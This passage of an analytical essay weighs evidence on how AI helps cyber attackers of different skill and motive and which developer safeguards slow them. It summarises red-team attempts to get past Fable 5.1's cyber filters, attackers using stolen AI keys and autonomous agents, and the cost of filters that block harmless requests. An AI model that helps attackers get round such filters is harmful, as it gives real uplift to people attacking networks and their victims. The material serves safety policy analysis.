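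Skill with AI may matter as well as skill at hacking. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the highest scorers rated themselves highly on both. AI errors affected 42% of participants with little or no AI experience, but only 17% of AI experts. A programmer who has never hacked may therefore gain more than a complete beginner. The only person tested in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) had a similar background, as a systems engineer with no hacking experience who used an AI hacking tool, but was also one of the researchers.

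The difference between replacing skill and multiplying it could explain much of the conflict between these results. As agents need less supervision, we expect more attacks to resemble RAND's second test. But none of these studies shows how motive affects uplift, because the participants had permission to attack and no reason to fear arrest.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest body of evidence on real attackers here comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only banned accounts with enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers recorded 13,873 malicious actions.

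Each account has a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's apparent threat, Claude's contribution to the harm the attacker sought, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Several things could explain that increase. Guru and colleagues found more attackers using Claude inside victims' networks, rather than only to prepare an attack. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Claude improved during the year, so the same person could have got more dangerous help from the same request. Because the figures are shares, the increase could also partly reflect a fall in the number of low-risk accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

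The score measures how concerned Anthropic should be rather than uplift. It adds its three parts, whereas the expected-harm formula multiplies its factors. An attacker who builds working malware but never uses it causes no harm under the formula, but can still get a high score. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, because it wants to find malware before anyone uses it. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

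The score also doesn't compare what attackers did with what they could have done without AI. An expert might have Claude run a break-in that the expert could have carried out by hand in a day, while a novice might use Claude to write a crude virus that the novice could not have written alone. The expert may get the higher score because the break-in is more dangerous, even though the novice gained more from Claude.

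For the same reason, we should be careful with the study's result on technical skill. The attackers' skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets. The figure more directly shows that unskilled attackers were sometimes about as worrying as skilled ones.

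We would expect this if AI were replacing skill, but two other things could also weaken the correlation. Anthropic had to judge attackers' skill largely from what they did with AI, which makes it hard to separate their ability from Claude's. Also, if accounts attracted attention only if their users were obviously skilled or asked for something obviously dangerous, unskilled users with harmless-looking requests would be missing from the data, making skill and danger look less closely related than they are.

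What attackers asked for distinguished them better. The 54 who used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others in a victim's network, averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which gives such activities the most weight. The number of methods an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. A cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk attackers used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's score to the software its operators built around Claude, which let the AI carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

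The study does not separate the accounts by motive, so it can't show whether hacktivists used Claude differently from criminals. Even average scores for each motive would show only which group worried Anthropic more. Some of the study's results also appear in Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, but they come from the same Anthropic data, so they are not independent confirmation.

### Nine estimates of added harm

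SaferAI published nine risk models in December 2025 to estimate how much harm AI adds. Murray and colleagues compared the yearly harm expected without AI to the yearly harm expected when attackers have unrestricted use of the best models of October 2025. The scenarios range from an OC1 amateur sending fraudulent emails to an OC5 state operation stealing weapons designs. Expected harm rose in seven of the nine. Murray and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the changes, so the table gives the direction of each one.

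| Scenario | Attacker's aim | Expected harm with AI | Main details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing and invoice fraud | Money | Up, by the most of any scenario | AI personalises emails and gathers information on victims |
| OC2 data theft using bought passwords | Money | Up | More attacks, but no better chance of success |
| OC2 theft and sale of network access | Money | Up | Better chance of success |
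| OC3 DDoS attack | Disruption, sometimes a ransom | Up | Better chance of success |
| OC3 ransomware, small company | Money | Up | More attackers and more successful attacks |
| OC3 ransomware, large company | Money | Down | Better chance of success, but lower estimated ransoms |
| OC4 sabotage, smaller power company | State sabotage | Up | Better chance of success |
| OC4 sabotage, large power company | State sabotage | Up | Better chance of success, but little help with sophisticated exploits |
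| OC5 espionage | State intelligence | Down | Fewer attacks, a lower chance of success and less damage per success |

Amateurs (OC1) gained the most, but above that level there was no clear relationship between an attacker's capability and the gain. In the two ransomware scenarios, which differ only in the size of the victim, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but barely increased the number targeting large ones. This fits the argument that cheaper attacks make smaller victims worthwhile.

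The small-company model, for example, assumes that without AI, 10 groups each attack 200 companies a year and succeed 6.4% of the time. Each success costs about $815,000, with $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, counting the 70% of victims who pay nothing. Multiplying these figures gives a little over $100 million a year. With the AI of October 2025, the estimates run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a nearly 200-fold range, so we can't learn much from the model about the size of AI's effect.

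Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in this scenario. Some did not expect technical help to remove the main obstacle, because joining an established ransomware operation can be harder than learning to hack. They pointed out that LockBit had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI can't supply that money or a criminal reputation.

Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the other eight scenarios by playing five different experts. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. In the one scenario that both humans and AI estimated, their probabilities were close, but the humans expected a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than 10 times as large. The AI estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low, and if they are too low by different amounts, the ranking could be wrong.

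The two decreases are especially doubtful. The AI estimators suggested that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but a skilled attacker could stop using a tool that didn't help. The estimators also tended to leave out rare, very large losses. Suppose an attack without AI costs its victim $1 million nine times out of ten and $31 million the tenth time, for an average of $4 million. If an estimator assumes AI doubles the usual loss but leaves out the rare one, it will put the average with AI at $2 million, and the model will show AI halving the harm.

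Even the count of seven out of nine needs care, because Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This excludes one of the main ideological threats, since pro-Russian hacktivists have broken into water systems with OC1 or OC2 methods.

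None of the nine scenarios is about a hacktivist or a terrorist. Murray and colleagues assume they can infer motive from the type of attacker and the method. This works for ransomware, but an extortionist and a hacktivist can steal the same database in the same way. They model data theft as financially motivated, although their description of possible victims mentions hacktivism.

Counting harm only in dollars makes this problem worse. Suppose a hacktivist causes the same $650,000 in recovery costs as the ransomware gang, demands nothing and publishes the victim's files. The recorded harm would be $165,000 lower than the gang's, even if the gang would have kept the files secret in return for payment. As in the French case, a dollar figure would also leave out any fear and harassment the leak caused. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical harm,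 but chose a single unit so they could compare scenarios.

The estimates are also old. They assume an AI that can solve roughly half the tasks in one set of hacking challenges and an eighth of those in a harder set. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026, and newer models have exceeded that projection. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI that could reliably solve every task in both sets, and estimated significantly higher harm. That estimate is probably a better guide to today's AI, but it has the same problems with motive and dollars.

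### Has AI levelled the field?

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic claims that AI has "leveled the playing field" between criminal groups and states. It argues that both can now use the same advanced capabilities, so they differ mainly in what they intend to do. As evidence, it cites a hacktivist, a group of extortionists and a suspected Russian espionage group that all used AI agents to attack many victims at once, which would previously have taken teams of skilled people.

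In May 2025, by contrast, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, much as it had argued in 2024. It expected most other attackers to use or adapt publicly available models, and thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

Part of this disagreement is about timing, since the NCSC was writing 16 months earlier, before agents could solve RAND's challenges for a few dollars each. Its forecast underestimated how much attackers could do with ordinary commercial models. Anthropic found one group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, whose AI agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The NCSC associated this kind of work with skilled attackers,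 although one of the students had already interned at a security company.

The two claims also differ in that the NCSC was describing the most that AI could add to advanced operations, while Anthropic's cases mostly involved familiar methods such as stolen passwords and exposed services. A hacktivist who uses the same model as a state still lacks the state's spies, money and years of access to foreign networks. The suspected Russian group had its AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and used the malware against governments and defence companies, which are probably harder to break into than the hacktivist's targets.

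The relative difference between weaker and stronger attackers can also shrink while the absolute difference grows. In the invented example of the novice and the criminal group, the novice had the larger relative gain, but the difference in expected harm between the two still grew.

The evidence that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers is most convincing for common attacks on poorly defended targets. Agents can do most of the work in these attacks, and the trials suggest that expertise matters less than it did. We have much less evidence about well-defended targets. RAND's test had no defenders, and Anthropic's report doesn't compare criminals and states attacking the same kind of victim.

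### Who is missing from the evidence

Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers. The attackers it misses probably differ from those it catches. A state with its own models has little reason to risk using an American company's, and a careful criminal may split requests across several services. If the most capable attackers are the best at avoiding detection, Anthropic's data will understate how much AI helps them.

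Anthropic sees only some attackers, and it chose only the most notable and novel cases for its September report. The report is therefore unlikely to include people who asked for malware, received code that didn't work and gave up, or experts who used Claude to save an hour on a routine attack.

Studying only successful attacks can make novices and experts look more alike than they are. Suppose 10,000 novices and 100 experts try to use AI in an attack, and 10 from each group succeed. The experts succeeded 10% of the time and the novices 0.1%, but a report on the 20 successes would contain equal numbers of both, and a reader might wrongly conclude that skill no longer mattered. The report would still accurately record that 10 novices had carried out serious attacks.

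The same problem affects comparisons by motive. A hacktivist who attacks political parties makes a more unusual case study than another fraudster, so hacktivists may be overrepresented in such reports. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see its models and safeguards, but it isn't obvious which way this would push its claims, because dramatic cases make Claude look both powerful and dangerous.

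The 832-account study avoids some of these problems because it covers many ordinary attackers, but it still leaves out those Anthropic did not detect or could not describe in enough detail. Anthropic could learn more from the same records by counting how many attackers with each motive tried to use Claude, how many got what they wanted from it, and how many then did any damage. Even rough counts would include failed attempts as well as successful ones, though Anthropic would often have to guess at the motive and could not follow many attacks once they left its systems.

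## What follows for threat models and safeguards

AI developers have to choose safeguards without reliable counts of how many attackers have each motive. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might develop and the protections it would then need. The thresholds for requiring these protections describe either the attackers' skill and resources or only what the model can do, and they hardly mention motive.

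### Which attackers the frameworks plan for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The attacker in this case is a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and a model crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

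The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. For these weapons, its "High" level covers helping novices, and its "Critical" level includes helping experts develop new threats. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework addresses uplift to attackers with low to medium resources, which covers much of the range between a lone novice and a state.

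Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that can automate the work of top research teams. At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even users backed by leading states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone.

For cyberattacks, the thresholds don't specify an attacker. According to SC Media, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could automate operations from start to finish, or automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. Anthropic sets out two tiers in a separate compliance framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run a whole operation alone and develop new methods of attack.

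Leaving out motive makes some sense, because a model has the same abilities whoever uses it. But Murray and colleagues point out that capability thresholds measure only a source of risk, and that capability tests often miss how attackers behave and whom they target. They compare these thresholds with American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. An AI developer that wanted a similar limit on harm would need to estimate how many people want to attack, so motive would matter a great deal.

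### How the newest system cards apply the thresholds

Developers publish their test results in system cards alongside new models. In September 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted users.

Anthropic could not easily tell whether the model crossed CB-1, so it applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, because the model's new ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Even so, biologists who tested the model gave it a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

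Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

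A model can therefore stay below CB-2 and still help a trained group considerably. In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In the card for Sonnet 5, a weaker model, Anthropic said the model gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already had expertise.

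In cyber, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though close to Tier 2. The model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against a version of Firefox with some of its defences removed, but Anthropic had not yet seen it develop a new method of attack. We can learn little from the tiers about who benefits. The French hacktivist's campaign, the ShinyHunters intrusions and the attacks on industrial equipment relied mostly on familiar methods, and people chose the targets. A model could therefore add a lot of this kind of harm without reaching Tier 2.

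In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach Critical, OpenAI's top threshold for cyber abilities. Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

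### Attackers the categories miss

A hybrid group might have eight members with a political cause, including two professional hackers, and $300,000 from past extortion. Its capabilities fall between those of a novice and those of a team with millions of dollars and several PhDs. Its cause may keep it going after victims stop paying, when a threat model for criminals would predict that it stops. It can also afford to buy an unpublished software flaw or bribe an employee, which a threat model for hacktivists would miss by assuming the group has little money.

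Anthropic's filters would still apply to this group, because they respond to what users ask for. But its recommendations for how well the filters should resist attack leave a gap. For models at CB-1, Anthropic recommends protection against individuals and relatively small teams. It reserves protection against well-resourced, determined attackers for models at higher thresholds. A small group that can pay someone to spend months trying to get around the filters falls between these two categories.

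The frameworks also leave out harm that is serious but not catastrophic. A searchable list of political opponents would not count as a catastrophe under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which leaves such cases to Anthropic's ordinary usage rules. Anthropic does test for some of these cases. Its September card describes simulated conversations about violent extremism, surveillance and political influence, including attempts to profile dissidents and activists. Some involve ordinary-looking tasks such as structuring data, which is close to what the French hacktivist asked for, and Anthropic counts even partial help as a failure. Without its production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, violent extremism and biological weapons, though Anthropic says the added safeguards reduced the difference.

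### Which safeguards slow which attackers

A safeguard works best when it takes away something the attacker can't easily replace. The table compares seven safeguards, based on rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Slows most | Who can get around it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Novices who depend on one model | People with other models or their own expertise | Refusals and weaker answers |
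| Account investigation | Long campaigns | Attackers who need only one conversation, or who can replace accounts | Loss of privacy, mistaken bans |
| Identity checks and trusted access | People with no suitable employer or institution | Insiders, state scientists, users of stolen accounts | Paperwork, and exclusion of independent researchers |
| Protection of access keys | Hacktivists and criminals using stolen AI access | Anyone able to pay for an account | Some inconvenience, but fewer thefts |
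| Delayed release | Everyone without early access | States with their own models | Waiting for useful tools |
| Sharing between developers | Attackers who switch companies | Users of open-weight models | One company's mistake can follow a user elsewhere |
| Hardening of targets | Opportunists of every motive | Patient, well-funded attackers | None for AI users; targets pay |

Fable 5.1 has two layers of cyber filters. The first is a detector that examines the model's internal activity during every conversation. It passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If the request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

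Outside testers found these filters hard to beat. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 help exploit known software flaws. It never got a working exploit from Fable alone. It did get one in four sessions, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. This suggests that filters work best against people who couldn't recognise useful fragments or put them together.

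Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests, also limits how much the filters can achieve. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, but this comparison doesn't show how much either model helps an attacker compared with having no AI. An attacker who gets help only from Opus 4.8 may still gain a lot, although that model has its own filters. paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

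There is little evidence yet of how filters on the strongest models affect real attackers. Anthropic found that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved Fable or Mythos, and in that case someone was illicitly copying a model's abilities. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and attackers had only about two months of that period to misuse Fable. It came out in June, was withdrawn because of US export controls, and returned in July with a new filter. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that this filter blocked the technique behind the export controls more than 99% of the time.

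The filters also affect legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, paddo reports a loss of 5.1 points on a programming benchmark, on tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden on defenders by letting Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, a method more often used by attackers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that users should compare a filtered Fable with having no Fable, since Anthropic would not have released it without filters.

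Account investigators can review weeks of activity and find a campaign that isn't visible in any single request. This works better against extortion gangs and state units, whose agents may work for days, than against lone terrorists, who may ask a few questions and then attack. A ban can't take back software that the attacker has already built, and some of the groups Anthropic banned returned within days.

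Trusted access gives risky abilities only to people who can show who they are and why they need them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations can apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. A lone hacktivist would have trouble passing this check. However, a scientist who doesn't know that their research is for a state weapons programme might pass it honestly, and an independent security researcher with no employer might fail it despite good intentions.

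Vetting has to cover contractors as well as customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters for biological weapons were missing from Anthropic's platforms for human feedback for 11 months. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

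Better protection of customers' keys would have mattered in several cases, including those of the French hacktivist and a ShinyHunters affiliate, who both ran attacks on stolen AI access. Spending limits, keys that expire and automatic searches for exposed keys would make such theft less rewarding. An attacker with money could open a paid account instead, but would leave payment records and could no longer hide behind someone else's account. These measures would inconvenience honest users little and protect them from large bills, so they seem worth adopting even if they stop few attackers.

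Delaying a release slows nearly everyone, but its benefit depends on what defenders do with the time. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 first to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, who could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. This helps most with widely used software, where one repair can protect millions of computers. It does little for a water utility or supermarket that has left a default password in place for years.

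Developers can share information to counter attackers who switch to another company's AI when one refuses them. Greyvibe used at least three companies' AI tools, and the platform that served life scientists sent blocked requests to more permissive models. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators and details of attackers' methods with its partners. Sharing the names of banned users would be riskier, because someone banned by mistake could lose access to every major AI service and might never learn why.

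Hardening targets is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on the attacker using a particular company's AI. Strong passwords stopped the Monterrey attacker at the gateway to the water system, even though Claude was helping the attacker throughout. A think tank can also delete old donor records so that a hacktivist has less to expose. The equivalent for weapons is to control materials, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA or for chemicals used in bombs. AI can help with the digital part of this work, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes spreading AI-powered defence widely. But small utilities and charities often lack the staff to install a fix after an AI has found one.

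### Open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids the developer's filters, investigations and identity checks. They don't need stolen keys, delayed releases no longer affect them, and other developers have no account to compare with their own records. The developer can test and restrict a model before publishing its weights, but can't withdraw it afterwards.

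For now, attackers who switch to open-weight models usually get less capable help, as those models' much weaker results in the Frenos and drone tests suggest. A filter on a leading model can therefore still reduce uplift, even if attackers have an alternative.

But this advantage is temporary. If open-weight models reach a given level of ability eight months after the leading models, a perfect filter on the leading models would delay attackers by eight months. That could be long enough to fix a popular program, but not to replace the control systems in thousands of water plants. For simple attacks on poorly protected targets, the filter may not delay attackers at all, because existing open-weight models may already be good enough.

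### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and its filter catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the company banned everyone flagged, it would lose about 105 innocent users for each attacker it removed.

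A second check helps a lot. If investigators correctly identify 90% of the flagged attackers and mistake 1% of the flagged innocent users for attackers, they will ban about 86 attackers and 100 innocent people, so nearly half of those banned will now be attackers. But at 15 minutes per case, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. These ban figures hold only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both tend to flag security researchers, many innocent researchers will fail both.

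Errors accumulate with repeated use. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each session instead of each user, and people had 200 sessions a year, about 18% of innocent users, or 1.8 million people, would trigger the filter at least once. Repetition also helps attackers. If a filter catches each attempt 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Companies therefore need to detect repeated attempts as well as block individual ones.

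False alarms are a much bigger problem when attackers are rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million users were fraudsters, the same filter would flag 9,500 of them and about 9,990 innocent people, so almost half of its alarms would be correct. If only one user were planning a mass killing, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people and have a 95% chance of also flagging that user.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Ten thousand people can put up with the nuisance of getting an answer from a slightly weaker model, but reporting that many to the police to find one attacker would be indefensible without much stronger evidence. So automatic filters should trigger only mild responses, and companies should ban or report users only after a person has examined the case.

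### Motive or behaviour?

A company that tried to stop terrorists by watching users with extreme political views would mostly watch innocent people, and could still miss many attackers. Suppose 100 of its 10 million users are attackers, and 50 of those attackers are among the 100,000 users who hold a particular extreme view. Someone with that view is then 50 times as likely to be an attacker as the average user, but 99.95% of the people being watched would be innocent, and the company would miss half of the attackers.

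The actual harm would be greater still, because people who know that a company is watching for certain opinions may stop discussing them. Journalists, historians and people worried about a radicalised relative have reason to ask about extremism. Attackers can avoid this profiling by not mentioning politics. The French hacktivist could have asked for most of the same code without expressing an opinion.

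Users' stated intentions aren't reliable. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be doing authorised security testing, as a real tester would. Behaviour is harder to fake, because an attacker eventually has to act against a target. In the study of 832 banned accounts, moving through a victim's network was a better sign of high risk than technical skill.

Behaviour can matter even without bad intent. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit. Their scoring method would still flag the case for an investigator, which seems right, since the exploit is dangerous whoever made it.

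Investigators still need to consider intent, because many harmful tasks look harmless one request at a time. Putting phone numbers into a common format is routine, but the purpose becomes fairly clear when the numbers come from stolen party membership lists and the user also matches them to national identity numbers and adds a search by name. The investigator needs to know what the user is building and whether the data is stolen, but not which party the user hates. A useful check is to ask whether the company would act the same way if the list named people from the opposite side.

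This suggests separating a user's purpose (what they are trying to do, such as break into a network without permission) from their motive (why they are doing it, whether for money, a cause or a state). Safeguards need evidence of purpose, but usually not of motive.

Once defenders have recognised an attack from the attacker's behaviour, knowing the motive helps them decide how to respond. If the attacker is an extortionist, the victim should prepare for a ransom demand and check its backups. If the attacker wants to expose political opponents, the people whose data was stolen may need a warning, and similar organisations may be attacked next. An investigator who recognises a state unit may also want to tell a government.

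A company should take an open statement of violent intent seriously, whatever cause the user gives. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, told his chatbot about his plan to kill the Queen. A company can infer very little from a user's silence about violence, so it can't treat that silence as a sign of safety.

### Frequent crime or rare catastrophe?

Suppose a developer has the money for only one of two projects. The first would prevent 5% of the $1 billion that scammers use its model to steal each year, saving $50 million a year. The second would halve the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If we value each life at $10 million, as before, this also saves an expected $50 million a year.

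The two projects are worth the same only because of the probability we chose for the attack. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, halving it would be worth $500 million. At 1 in 100,000, it would be worth $5 million. Too few such attacks have happened to tell which probability is right, whereas with fraud the developer could see within months whether losses were falling.

There is a good case for devoting some resources to preventing frequent crime, even if catastrophes seem worse in theory. Frequent crime has many real victims, and the developer can learn which measures work against it. Someone who always prioritises the largest imaginable harm can also justify almost any restriction by imagining a worse attack.

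An attack that kills 100,000 people can't be reversed, unlike a stolen payment, which a company can sometimes refund. Banks, police and insurers already deal with fraud, whereas an AI developer may be one of very few organisations able to stop someone from getting expert help with a new pathogen. Society also can't wait for several such attacks to learn how likely they are. For these reasons, it seems right to give catastrophic attacks more weight than their expected cost in dollars would suggest, although there is no obvious way to decide how much more.

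The choice is easier in practice because the two kinds of harm need different safeguards. Few people need detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block such requests broadly and accept many false alarms. Millions of people need help with code and emails, so broad filters against hacking or fraud would do much more damage. Investigators and better protection of access keys work better against those crimes. The two goals still compete for investigators' time, and broad biological filters mostly burden legitimate biologists. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic restricted some dual-use biology even though it judged the model to be below CB-2, so researchers who can't get through its verification programme lose some help with their work as a precaution against an attack that may never happen.
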